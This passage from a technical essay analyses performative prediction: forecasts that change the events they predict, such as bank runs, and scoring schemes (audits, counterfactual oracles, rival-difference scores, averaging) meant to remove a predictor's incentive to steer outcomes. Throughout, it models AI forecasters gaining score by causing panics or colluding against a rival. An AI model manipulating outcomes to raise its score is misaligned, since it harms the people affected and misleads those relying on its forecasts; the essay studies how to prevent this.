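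The second result is hard to get. For a conditional forecast, the principal needs at least two results under each condition, and a bank can't face the same front page twice. Two similar banks could stand in for repeated trials, but only if their results are independent once the forecast is published. If a shared rumour can make both fail, the expected penalty also includes the covariance of the two results, and the predictor can gain by reducing it. If the banks always have the same result, the product is the ordinary quadratic penalty. For a one-off event, the principal needs some other measure of how uncertain the event was. A second forecaster's score on the same event could supply it.

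### Audits

Chan adds an audit to the scoring of binary forecasts. The forecaster pays a fine if the audit fails, and the chance of failure grows with the distance between the report and the event's probability before the forecast. In his two models of influence, adding this fine to a strictly proper score does not make the honest report optimal, except in special cases such as a probability of exactly one half. In all other cases, a small misreport increases the forecaster's expected payoff, because near the honest report the gain from influence grows in proportion to the error, while the expected fine grows only with the square of the error.

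Larger fines shrink the misreport. In the linear example, Chan's formula gives a best report of 0.633 when the expected fine equals the squared error, and 0.608 when the expected fine is five times the squared error.

Chan proposes replacing the score with a fixed payment, so that only the audit gives the forecaster an incentive to be accurate. Under his assumptions this works for any influence function, but the result depends heavily on them. The forecaster's chance of failing the audit depends on how far the forecast is from the true probability, so someone must be able to find out that probability, as Chan acknowledges. He also says it is unclear how anyone would impose the fine on an algorithm.

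His standard of honesty also allows a report to pass the audit while badly misinforming anyone who reads it. In the model where extreme forecasts pull the event back towards 50%, suppose the event had a 90% chance before the forecast was published. The audited forecaster reports 90%, and publishing that number lowers the event's probability to about 64%.

### Training against a fixed outcome

Another approach keeps the score and changes how the developer adjusts the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performatively stable* if it is the best response to the outcome distribution it produces. Under a strictly proper score, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

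A developer can look for such a point by retraining repeatedly: publish a forecast, see what distribution follows, fit the next forecast to that distribution, and repeat. In the linear example, a forecast that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.68, 0.632 and 0.613, approaching 0.6. In the bank run, the starting forecast determines whether the process ends in calm or panic. The score's higher reward for predictable outcomes has no effect on which one it reaches.

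Gradient training on observed outcomes works similarly if the update treats each outcome as a given. The average step then follows the accuracy term and omits the influence term. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this procedure settles at a fixed point if it starts nearby and the prediction's influence there is weak enough. Otherwise it may not settle. In the epidemic example, retraining would make the prediction swing between many infections and few for as long as officials kept responding to it.

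*No-regret learning* is another way to achieve this. Regret is the difference between the predictor's score and the score that the best alternative reports would have received on the same outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecasts need not converge and could move between fixed points indefinitely. The result depends on holding the outcomes fixed. If each alternative report is instead scored on the outcome it would have caused, a predictor must exploit its influence to have no regret.

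I find these procedures attractive for a developer who controls training, because they need no knowledge of f and no unusual scores. But they constrain the training update, and a developer can easily bring the incentive back by accident. Reinforcement learning that adjusts reports based on their total score favours manipulation again, as does searching over training settings and keeping the run that scored best. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that a model trained with the right incentives may pursue a different objective on new questions. The procedures don't change the score's incentive for a predictor that already understands its influence and tries to maximise its score, such as a human forecaster paid by results.

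### Scoring only unread answers

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's *counterfactual oracle*, a random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the designers score only those hidden answers. When people read the answer, the oracle receives a constant reward. Its report can't affect the outcome in any scored case, so an ordinary strictly proper score makes it report the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast. This works for any number of outcomes and any influence function, provided that the oracle can't affect the device and the hidden answer doesn't leak.

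This method gives the designers little data. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, they get one scored forecast per hundred questions, and they have to do without that answer. The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, while a newspaper reader wants to know what will happen now that the forecast is published. If the bank would have a 5% chance of a run with no forecast, the oracle reports 5%, and publishing that figure raises the chance to about 8.5%. The forecast and the outcome differ even more in the epidemic example. The oracle correctly warns of many infections if nobody reads the forecast, but officials read it and impose distancing, and few infections follow.

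## How does scoring against a rival work, and what cancels?

A principal who wants to penalize a forecaster only for its error can estimate that error from two results under the same forecast, but a one-off event gives only one result. A second forecaster is usually easier to find than a second event. Both forecasters face the same uncertainty about the event, so subtracting one score from the other removes the contribution of that uncertainty without anyone having to measure it.

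### Paying the difference

Let two predictors report p₁ and p₂ for the same event, neither seeing the other's report first. Write y for the result, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The principal scores both reports with the same strictly proper score and pays predictor 1

R₁ = S(p₁, y) − S(p₂, y).

Predictor 2 gets the same amount with the opposite sign, so one predictor's gain is the other's loss. With n predictors, each gets its own score minus the average of the others' scores:

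Rᵢ = S(pᵢ, y) − [sum of S(pⱼ, y) over the other predictors j] / (n − 1).

These payments also sum to zero for every result.

Suppose the reports are 0.7 and 0.6 and the principal uses the quadratic score. If the event happens, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.16, so predictor 1 receives 0.07 from predictor 2. If it does not happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.36, so predictor 1 pays predictor 2 0.13. In effect, the two have made a bet that the predictor with the higher report wins if the event happens. The bet is fair if the event's true probability is 0.65, halfway between the reports.

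The difference between winning and losing this bet is 0.20, which equals g(0.7) − g(0.6), the difference between the two predictors' stakes in the event. A lone predictor that reports 0.7 has a stake of 0.40. When two rivals report the same number, they have no bet, and neither gains or loses anything if the event happens.

### Where the rule comes from

The decision analysts Kilgour and Gerchak devised this payment for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Their 2004 paper, *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, extended scoring rules to several forecasters of one event. They wanted a scheme that was anonymous, neutral and truth-inducing, and obtained one by centring each forecaster's payment at the average payment to all the others. They intended it for betting among several parties and for surveys with a fixed budget. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability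 Scoring Rule*, describes their rule as self-financing, because the forecasters share a reward pool that the organiser sets in advance and can set at zero.

In the mechanism from *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008), participants can stake different amounts. A participant who wagers m gets back m × (1 + s − s̄), where s is the participant's score, between 0 and 1, and s̄ is the average of everyone's scores weighted by their wagers. The total paid out equals the total wagered, whatever the outcome. Raising s also raises s̄, but by less, so an honest report is still best. When n participants wager equal amounts, profits are (n − 1)/n times those under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. That factor keeps anyone from gaining by splitting a wager among several accounts.

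The proof of honesty holds the event's probability fixed while a participant considers different reports. A later version, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014), also assumes that people's beliefs do not change in response to what others do. Neither result covers a report that changes the event.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses the n-predictor rule for its Peer score. Its *Scores FAQ* defines this as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the mean log score of everyone else who forecast the question. If three forecasters report 90%, 70% and 50% and the event happens, they get about +42, +4 and −46. The site then averages each forecaster's score over the time the question was open. Metaculus says the Peer score compensates for the difficulty of the question. This addresses the problem Gneiting and Raftery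 warned about, in which forecasters score better in places where the weather is easier to predict.

In Metaculus tournaments since March 2024, however, a forecaster's share of the prize pool has been proportional to the square of the sum of their Peer scores, and a negative sum earns nothing. Squaring rewards risk, because a forecaster with a sum of 100 who takes an even gamble on gaining or losing 50 has an average square of 12,500, compared with 10,000 without the gamble. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

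Contests that reward only the winner distort reports more directly. Suppose two forecasters both believe the event has a 70% chance, and one reports 70%. If the other reports 71%, it wins whenever the event happens, which gives it a 70% chance of the prize instead of a tie. If the reward were the score difference, reporting 71% would lose 0.0001 on average. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* finds that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025), contestants can also improve their chance of winning by reporting more moderate beliefs, but two contestants are approximately truthful if they are uncertain enough about the events and about who is the better forecaster. The cancellation derived below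 therefore requires that predictors are rewarded with the score difference itself and care only about its expected value.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) uses payments to prevent manipulation. A principal asks several predictors what would happen under each available action, chooses an action, and scores the predictors against each other on the outcome. The preprint allows the principal to add a constant to each payment. The version published under the same title at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference (Hudson 2025) allows the principal to add any function of the rivals' reports instead. In both versions, Hudson proves that no other symmetric scoring rule can guarantee, in this setting, both that the principal takes the best action and that the predictors describe its consequences honestly. The cancellation does not require a choice of actions and is easier to see with a single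 event.

### The part that cancels

Let q be the event's probability after the reports have had their effects. The expected score of a report p is G(q) − D(q, p), the score of a perfect forecast minus the loss from error. Subtracting the rival's expected score gives

E[R₁] = [G(q) − D(q, p₁)] − [G(q) − D(q, p₂)] = D(q, p₂) − D(q, p₁).

The term G(q), which rewarded a lone predictor for making the event more predictable, drops out. The derivation makes no assumption about how q came about, so the reports may influence the event equally, unequally, or not at all. With n predictors, the expected payment is the average of the rivals' divergences minus the predictor's own. G(q) drops out completely only if the weights on the rivals' scores add up to one. If the principal subtracted only half of the rival's score, half of G(q) would remain.

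In the linear example, a lone predictor raised its report from the correct 0.6 to 0.8 because this lowered its expected penalty from 0.240 to 0.232. Now add a rival that reports 0.6, and suppose that only predictor 1's report affects the event. The arithmetic is as follows:

| | Predictor 1 reports 0.6 | Predictor 1 reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Penalty from uncertainty, the same for both | 0.2400 | 0.2176 |
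| Penalty from predictor 1's error | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Penalty from the rival's error | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Expected payment to predictor 1 | 0 | −0.0080 |

Predictor 1's penalty still falls by 0.008, but the rival's falls by 0.016, because the rival benefits from the more predictable event and has a smaller error. Predictor 1 therefore loses 0.008 by doing what was best for it without a rival.

The two divergences still depend on q. For the quadratic score, the expected payment is

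E[R₁] = (q − p₂)² − (q − p₁)² = 2(p₁ − p₂)(q − (p₁ + p₂)/2).

With reports of 0.7 and 0.6, each percentage point added to the event's probability raises predictor 1's expected score by 0.002 and lowers predictor 2's by the same amount. Predictors that disagree therefore still have an incentive to influence the event, in opposite directions. Hudson explains the mechanism by saying that any score increase from a shift in the outcome distribution is exactly offset by an equal increase for the other predictors, which is true when the reports agree. When they differ, only the part of the change that both scores share is certain to cancel.

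### The incentive to change a report

For a lone predictor, the best report balanced an accuracy term against an influence term. The same calculation works with a rival. Let F(p₁, p₂) be the event's probability given both reports, and let F₁ be its slope with respect to predictor 1's report, with the rival's report held fixed. When both report p, the probability is f(p), where f is the influence function of Oesterheld and colleagues. Both predictors know F. With q = F(p₁, p₂), the expected payment is

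E[R₁] = G(p₁) + g(p₁)·(q − p₁) − G(p₂) − g(p₂)·(q − p₂).

Differentiating predictor 1's own score with respect to p₁ gives the lone predictor's two terms again, with F₁ as the slope. The rival's score depends on p₁ only through q, so it contributes −g(p₂)·F₁. At any best report strictly between 0 and 1,

g′(p₁)·(q − p₁) + F₁·(g(p₁) − g(p₂)) = 0.

The accuracy term is the same as for a lone predictor. In the influence term, the slope now multiplies the difference between the two predictors' stakes instead of the whole stake g(p). If the reports are equal, this difference is zero, so the influence term is zero too. The condition then reduces to g′(p)·(q − p) = 0, and since g′ is positive for the quadratic and logarithmic scores, q must equal p. An agreed prediction strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be an equilibrium only if it is a fixed point.

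Suppose both predictors in the linear example report 0.8, the number a lone predictor would choose. The event then has probability 0.68. The influence term that kept the lone predictor at 0.8 is now zero, so each predictor gains by reporting a little less than the other. If predictor 1 moves to 0.7 and predictor 2 stays at 0.8, predictor 1 expects to gain 0.014 if only predictor 2's report affects the event, 0.018 if the event depends on the average of the two reports, and 0.022 if only predictor 1's own report affects it.

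The two predictors could agree to stay at 0.8, but their payments would still sum to zero, just as they do at 0.6. A more predictable event gives them no surplus to share, so they lack the usual reason for rivals to collude.

The influence term vanishes at equal reports whatever the value of F₁, so this local cancellation requires equal reports but not equal influence. But the first-order condition establishes only that the payment is flat at an agreed fixed point. That point can be a minimum, in which case even a small change of report increases the payment. A large change may also increase the payment where a small one does not. The size of each predictor's influence matters in both cases.

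### Why every equilibrium pays zero

Hudson states as a lemma that in any equilibrium, every predictor's expected payment is zero. With two predictors, either can switch to its rival's number. Their scores are then identical for every result, so the payment is zero however the switch affects the event. In equilibrium, no switch can raise a predictor's expected payment, so each must expect at least zero. Since the payments sum to zero, neither can expect more.

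With three or more predictors, copying one rival doesn't guarantee matching the rivals' average score, because that rival may score below it. Under the quadratic score, a predictor can instead report the mean of its rivals' reports. Suppose the rivals report 0.4 and 0.8, and the third predictor reports 0.6. If the event happens, the rivals' average penalty is 0.20 and the third predictor's is 0.16. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.36. The third predictor gains 0.04 either way, which is the variance of its rivals' reports. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, observed that the wagering rules of Lambert and colleagues allow such guaranteed gains. For other smooth, strictly proper scores, the predictor can choose the report whose stake equals the average of its rivals' stakes. A predictor can therefore always secure at least zero, and the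 lemma follows as before.

These guaranteed gains also rule out disagreement. If a predictor's rivals disagree, it can guarantee itself a strictly positive payment, but in equilibrium every predictor expects zero. With three or more predictors, every equilibrium is therefore unanimous. The first-order condition implies that a unanimous equilibrium report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point, however unequal the predictors' influence.

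Two predictors have no such guaranteed gain, but they would still disagree in equilibrium only by coincidence. Under the quadratic score, if two equilibrium reports differ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1, the event's probability must be exactly halfway between them. The two first-order conditions then require each report's influence slope to be exactly one half.

These results describe equilibria but don't guarantee that one exists. There may be none when one report has much more influence than the other. The results also assume that the predictors hold the same beliefs about the event and about how their reports affect it.

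### Indifference between outcomes

In the bank run example, a lone predictor choosing among the three correct forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) would prefer 0.1 or 0.9, because its expected quadratic penalty is 0.150 lower there than at 0.6. Two rivals that agree on any of the three each score zero.

Competition also gives predictors that agree no incentive to confuse each other by making events harder to predict. If the run's probability moves from 0.9 to 0.6 and both predictors forecast this correctly, both penalties rise by 0.150 and the difference between them is still zero.

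This indifference extends to outcomes that the principal cares about. Two newspaper AIs that agree on 0.9 and cause a panic get the same score as two that agree on 0.1 and keep depositors calm, so they have no reason to prefer or avoid the panic. Hudson regards treating outcomes symmetrically as an advantage, because the principal does not have to write its preferences over all possible outcomes into the score. The principal must then secure the outcomes it prefers in some other way, such as through its choice of action.

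### Fixed benchmarks and subsidies

A principal with only one predictor might subtract the score of a fixed benchmark forecast p₀, such as last year's frequency. The same algebra gives an expected payment of D(q, p₀) − D(q, p). G(q) cancels again, but D(q, p₀) grows as the event's probability moves away from p₀, so the predictor gains by making the benchmark wrong.

A benchmark that always predicts 50% cancels nothing. Its penalty under the quadratic score is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting its score adds the same constant to the predictor's score in every outcome. The predictor's best report is therefore the same as with no benchmark. Metaculus uses a 50% benchmark for yes-or-no questions in its other main score, the Baseline score. This score is intended to show whether a prediction beat chance, and it does that well, but it would be no better than the raw log score at preventing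 manipulation.

For other benchmarks, the influence term is f′(p)·(g(p) − g(p₀)), which is zero only if the report equals the benchmark or the predictor has no influence. In the linear example with the quadratic score, the best report works out at 1.8 − 2p₀ for benchmarks in the following range:

| Benchmark p₀ | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected payment for the best report | Expected payment for the correct report, 0.6 |
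|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |

A benchmark below 0.6 leads the predictor to exaggerate, and one above 0.6 leads it to understate. With a benchmark of 0.70, the predictor pushes the event's probability close to 50%, so a badly chosen benchmark can reward making the outcome less predictable. Only a benchmark of 0.6 removes the incentive, and a principal who could choose that number would already have the correct forecast. A rival can supply the number without the principal knowing it, because the rival is also rewarded for accuracy.

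The bank run example shows how harmful a reasonable-looking benchmark can be. Suppose the newspaper scores its AI against a standing estimate of a 10% chance of a run. A correct forecast of 0.1 earns nothing, because it only matches the benchmark, while a correct forecast of 0.9 earns 0.8² = 0.64. Because the standing estimate is low, the AI would be rewarded for a panic.

Subsidised prediction markets have a similar weakness. In one common design, a sponsor posts an opening forecast p₀, and each trader who changes the market's forecast receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The intermediate scores cancel, so the payments sum to the final forecast's score minus the score of p₀. The sponsor pays this total, so traders as a group gain from outcomes on which p₀ scores badly.

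If the market also informs a decision, traders may prefer the action for which the opening forecast was least accurate. Suppose the opening forecast gives an event a 50% chance under each of two actions, but the true probability is 90% under the first and 60% under the second. Under the quadratic score, correcting the forecast earns 0.16 if the principal takes the first action and 0.01 if it takes the second. The traders therefore want the first action, whether or not it is better for the principal. Without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, so the traders have no such common interest.

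Human experts may still need a subsidy to take part. Experts who agree with each other can expect to earn nothing from the score difference, so it won't compensate them for the work of forecasting. Lambert and colleagues note a theorem by Milgrom and Stokey that, under certain conditions, fully rational people with the same prior beliefs should not trade with each other in a zero-sum market. A flat participation fee avoids the problem without changing the incentives, because experts receive it whatever they report and whatever happens. Kilgour and Gerchak's externally fixed subsidies can serve this purpose. The extra term in Hudson's conference version is also harmless when all reports are simultaneous, because it depends only on the rivals' reports, which a predictor can't change. But a bonus that depends on the outcome can restore the incentive to manipulate it. If the newspaper paid each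 AI an extra 0.1 whenever a run occurred, both would again want a run.

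## What happens when the outcome depends on the average of the predictions?

Whether an agreed fixed point is an equilibrium depends on how much one report can change the event's probability by itself. Suppose the principal publishes the average of the two reports, as a newspaper might do with two AIs' forecasts, and readers respond only to this number. The event then has probability q = f((p₁ + p₂)/2), and each predictor has half of the influence. The results below depend on these equal weights, and they would also be different if the principal published one of the reports at random.

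### When breaking an agreement pays

Suppose all the predictors report p, so that each expects a payment of zero, and one of them switches to p′. The switch changes the event's probability to q′, and the predictor that switched now expects

S(p′, q′) − S(p, q′).

A predictor therefore gains by switching from p to p′ exactly when p′ scores better than p on q′, the distribution that the switch produces. This condition is the same for any number of predictors, because the others all still report p, so their average score is S(p, q′).

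The reports p and p′ each correspond to a tangent to the bowl G, and the report with the higher tangent at q′ scores better. For the quadratic score, the two tangents cross halfway between p and p′, so leaving an agreed fixed point benefits a predictor only if the event's probability moves more than halfway to the new report. The crossing point is different for other scores. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the tangents for 0.10 and 0.75 cross at about 0.39, while the halfway point is 0.425. As the switch gets smaller, the crossing approaches the halfway point under any smooth score. If one report moves the event's probability by more than half a point for each point of its own change, even a tiny departure from the fixed point benefits the predictor.

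With two predictors and equal weights, the published average is the halfway point between the predictions. Under the quadratic score, a predictor therefore gains by leaving a fixed point when the event's probability moves further from that point than the average does, in the same direction.

### The linear example

A lone predictor in the linear example reported 0.8, although the only correct forecast was 0.6. To see what two predictors do, write d₁ = p₁ − p* and d₂ = p₂ − p* for the distances of their reports from the fixed point. The published average is (d₁ + d₂)/2 away from the fixed point, and the event's probability is a times as far away. The gap between them is

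q − (p₁ + p₂)/2 = −(1 − a)(d₁ + d₂)/2.

Under the quadratic score, predictor 1's expected payment is this gap multiplied by 2(p₁ − p₂), which gives

E[R₁] = (1 − a)(d₂² − d₁²).

Predictor 1 controls only d₁. If the slope is below 1, Predictor 1 does best by setting d₁ to zero, whatever Predictor 2 reports. The same reasoning applies to Predictor 2, so both report 0.6 and the event has probability 0.6.

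The factor 1 − a sets the strength of the incentive. If the rival reports the fixed point, reporting 10 points away from it lowers a predictor's score by 0.0100 when forecasts have no influence, 0.0060 at a slope of 0.4 and only 0.0005 at a slope of 0.95. At a slope of exactly 1, the event's probability equals whatever average the principal publishes, so both predictors score zero whatever they report. A negative slope makes the incentive stronger than it is without influence. At a slope of −0.4, for example, the same report lowers the score by 0.0140. Competition therefore rewards accuracy least when readers follow the forecast most closely, and the reward may then be too small to justify the effort of finding the fixed point.

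A straight line with a slope above 1 would run outside the range from 0 to 1, so steeper slopes occur only along part of a curve. If f is curved but its slope stays below 1 everywhere, there is still exactly one fixed point. The event's probability is lower than any average above the fixed point and higher than any average below it. The fixed point remains an equilibrium, and a predictor that reports it never expects to lose to a rival. But reporting it may no longer be the best reply to a rival that has made a mistake.

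### When the rival is wrong

Even in the linear case, the best report can be an inaccurate one. Take a slope of 0.8 with the fixed point still at 0.6, and suppose that predictor 2 wrongly reports 0.8. Predictor 1 knows this and considers three reports:

| Predictor 1's report | Published average | Event's probability | Predictor 1's error | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.0080 |
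| 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.040 | 0 |

If predictor 1 reported 0.733, the event would have exactly that probability. But predictor 1 expects almost twice the score from reporting 0.6, even though that report is off by 8 percentage points. The lower report reduces the event's probability, moving it further from the rival's report, so the rival's penalty of 0.0144 more than offsets predictor 1's penalty of 0.0064. The score difference was meant to remove this kind of incentive to manipulate the outcome, but the incentive remains because the reports differ. Predictors with different beliefs about the event would face it regularly.

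The average is more accurate here than either report, because one report is too low and the other too high. The newspaper prints an average of 0.70, and the event has probability 0.68.

### More than two predictors

With n predictors and equal weights, one report moves the average by 1/n of its own change and the event by a/n. By the halfway test, a predictor gains by leaving an agreed fixed point only if a/n exceeds one half. In the linear case, a predictor who switches by d loses (1 − 2a/n)d², so the fixed point is an equilibrium as long as the slope is below n/2. For a curved f, a slope that never exceeds n/2 is enough. The slope can therefore be as high as 1.5 with three predictors and 5 with ten.

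Larger numbers also help when the others are wrong. Under the quadratic score, an informed predictor's best report misses the event's probability by a/n times the gap between that report and its rivals' average. With the slope of 0.8 from the last example and every rival at 0.8, the results are as follows:

| Number of predictors | Informed predictor's best report | Event's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
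| 2 | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.004 |

One predictor among ten can do little to move the outcome away from its rivals' prediction, so it mostly forecasts the outcome that their mistaken prediction will cause.

This assumes that predictors change their reports one at a time. Hudson also defines a *strong equilibrium*, in which no group can gain by changing its reports together. Suppose n − 1 predictors jointly leave the fixed point and the remaining one stays. The group has (n − 1)/n of the influence, so by the halfway test it gains if the slope exceeds n/(2(n − 1)). That threshold is 1 for two predictors, 0.75 for three and about 0.56 for ten, so adding predictors makes manipulation easier for a large group, even though it makes it harder for any one predictor. The predictors still cannot increase their combined payment, but the group can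 take money from the one who stays.

### The bank run

In the bank run, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct forecasts, suppose the newspaper now asks two AIs and prints their average. An average between 0.1 and 0.6 leads to a run with a probability lower than the average, and an average between 0.6 and 0.9 leads to one with a higher probability. The table shows what happens when the AIs agree on a correct forecast and one of them switches:

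| Agreed forecast | One AI switches to | Published average | Probability of a run | Payment to the AI that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.476 | +0.0384 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.415 | +0.0638 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.660 | +0.0021 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.246 | +0.0648 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.476 | −0.0384 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.538 | −0.0213 |

Only the agreement on 0.1 is still an equilibrium. If both AIs say 0.9, one of them can say 0.1 instead and bring the average down to 0.5. This calms depositors enough to lower the run's probability to 0.476, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, so the AI that switched scores better. If both say 0.6, either can score better with even a small change, because the slope of f there is 1.225. If both say 0.1, one AI can raise the average to at most 0.55, but the run's probability stays below the average, so the AI that raised its prediction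 scores worse. Under the logarithmic score, 0.1 is also the only equilibrium, though by a narrow margin.

An AI that reports 0.1 also expects a positive payment if its rival reports anything else, so it can choose 0.1 without knowing which of the three correct forecasts its rival plans to report.

The score leads to calm here only because the tipping point is at 0.6, where one AI can drag the average across it from 0.9 but not from 0.1. Suppose the tipping point were 0.4, with the other two correct forecasts unchanged. One AI could then push the average across it from below but not from above, and panic would be the only equilibrium. With a tipping point of 0.5, one AI could push the average across it from either side. No pair of definite reports would then be an equilibrium, and the two AIs could only randomise.

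With a third AI, all three correct forecasts become equilibria, because the slope of this f never exceeds 1.245, which is below the threshold of 1.5 for three predictors. If one of the three AIs switches from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls only to 0.633, which is still above the tipping point. The run then has probability 0.640, and the AI that switched loses 0.225. The third AI therefore makes honest agreement stable, even when the AIs agree on a panic.

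Hudson finds a related limit for a principal who chooses between actions by averaging the predictors' reports. With two predictors, the principal is guaranteed to take the best action. With three or more, the guarantee fails because one predictor cannot always shift the average far enough to correct an error that the others share. Hudson recovers the guarantee by requiring a strong equilibrium, in which no group of predictors can all gain by changing their reports together. This would not help the newspaper, because with three AIs, two can gain by moving together away from any of the correct forecasts. Two AIs that move from 0.9 to 0.1 each gain 0.146, and two that move from 0.1 to 1 each gain 0.151.

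### Small traders in a market

Averaging reduces manipulation to some extent even when each predictor simply keeps its own score. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a simplified prediction market in which each trader submits one report. Trader i has weight wᵢ, its share of the market's capital, and the weights add up to one. The market's prediction is the weighted average of the reports, and f turns this average into the event's probability q. Each trader then receives its own proper score. With two outcomes, their bound on a trader's error in equilibrium becomes

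|q − pᵢ| ≤ wᵢ · |f′| · |g(pᵢ)| / g′(pᵢ),

where f′ is the influence slope at the market's prediction. Apart from the weight, this is the lone predictor's error. A trader with little capital can barely move the event, so it earns most by being accurate. If every weight is small enough, all the reports, the market's prediction and the event's probability lie close together. The bound resembles a 2022 result by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner on firms whose predictions influence their markets.

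In the linear example with a slope of 0.4 and the quadratic score, equal traders would behave as follows:

| Number of traders | Report when each keeps its own score | Event's probability | Report under the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | no rival |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.6007 | 0.6003 | 0.600 |

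The bound applies to each trader separately, so one large trader can make the average inaccurate even when the small traders are accurate. Suppose one trader in this example has half the capital and fifty others have 1% each. The large trader reports about 0.637, the small ones report about 0.610, and the event has probability 0.609. The market's prediction is 0.623, which is less accurate than any small trader's report. Oesterheld and colleagues point out this oddity and add that people who noticed it might start following the small traders. The outcome would then no longer depend on the weighted average.

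The same appendix remarks that typical market rules subtract another trader's score and that this subtraction "does not matter for the game". That would be true if the event's probability were fixed, because a trader's report would then have no effect on the score being subtracted. In the model as written, however, the rival's score depends on the outcome, and the trader's report influences the outcome. Subtracting the score of trader j changes trader i's first-order condition from

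g′(pᵢ)·(q − pᵢ) + wᵢ·f′·g(pᵢ) = 0

to

g′(pᵢ)·(q − pᵢ) + wᵢ·f′·(g(pᵢ) − g(pⱼ)) = 0.

With two equal traders, this is the difference between reporting 0.65 and reporting 0.60. The slip does not affect the proof of the bound, which uses the scores without subtraction. It also matters little when every trader is small, since both influence terms contain the factor wᵢ. With two or three predictors, though, the subtraction accounts for most of the reduction in the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

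*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap as a difference between two kinds of equilibrium among competing machine learners whose models jointly shape the data. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each learner's model is the best one for the data that the models together produce, taking those data as given. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no learner can gain by changing its model, even counting the change's effect on the data. When two predictors each keep their own score in the linear example, the stable equilibrium is 0.60 and the Nash equilibrium is 0.65. Using the score difference instead moves the Nash equilibrium to 0.60 as well.

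That helps a developer, because stable equilibria are usually easier to reach. Narang and colleagues show that repeated retraining finds them efficiently under mild assumptions, while efficient methods for finding Nash equilibria need stronger ones. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the usual assumptions also ensure that there is only one stable equilibrium. The bank run has three, so it must violate those assumptions. If two AIs both start near 0.9, retraining would leave them there, although each could then gain by switching to 0.1.

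### What the principal can check

The slope conditions all concern f, which the principal usually does not know. Without knowing the slope, the principal cannot tell whether an equilibrium exists, or conclude from the predictors' agreement alone that they have reached one.

Measuring the slope takes a lot of data. Past records are a poor guide because forecasts tend to be higher for events that were already more likely. The principal could instead publish 0.5 for some events and 0.7 for similar ones, regardless of what the predictors said, and compare how often the events in each group happen. In the linear example, it would need about 1,200 events per group to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.1. It would also be publishing numbers that it had no reason to believe.

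Researchers who compute Nash equilibria in such games usually assume that the influence function is linear, as *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) notes. Some fit the function to pairs of past decisions and the data that followed. This could badly mislead the newspaper in the bank run example. If it had only ever printed averages between 0.05 and 0.15, it would estimate a slope of about 0.4 and conclude that it was well below the limit. Its past forecasts would not have revealed that the slope exceeds 1 for every average between 0.30 and 0.77.

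## Is publishing one prediction at random as good as publishing the average?

The average of two forecasts can be a number that neither predictor believes. A principal who would rather publish a forecast that one of them made can choose between the two by coin toss. The predictors report without seeing each other's reports, and readers respond only to the published one, so the event has probability f(p₁) or f(p₂). The principal then scores both reports on the outcome and gives each predictor its own score minus the other's, whichever report was published.

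While the predictors are writing their forecasts, each has an even chance of being published, so their exposure is equal. After the coin flip, only the predictor whose forecast was published has any influence. The shape of f determines whether equal exposure in advance is enough.

### When the coin toss and the average agree

The expected score S(p, q) is a straight line in q for every proper score. A predictor facing a coin toss between two probabilities therefore expects the same payment as if the event simply had their average,

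q̄ = (f(p₁) + f(p₂))/2.

When the principal publishes the average report, the event has probability f((p₁ + p₂)/2). If f is linear, this equals the probability under random publication for any pair of reports. The expected payments are then equal too, so the predictors have the same incentives under either design.

Suppose the linear influence function has a slope of 0.8 and a fixed point of 0.6, and predictor 1 reports 0.6 while its rival wrongly reports 0.8. If the average is published, predictor 1's expected score is 0.0080. If a coin toss decides which report is published, its expected score is 0.040 when its own report is chosen, because the event then has probability 0.60, and −0.024 when the rival's is chosen, because the probability is then 0.76. The mean of these two scores is also 0.0080. The coin toss makes the scores more variable, but this doesn't matter to a predictor that maximizes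 only its expected score.

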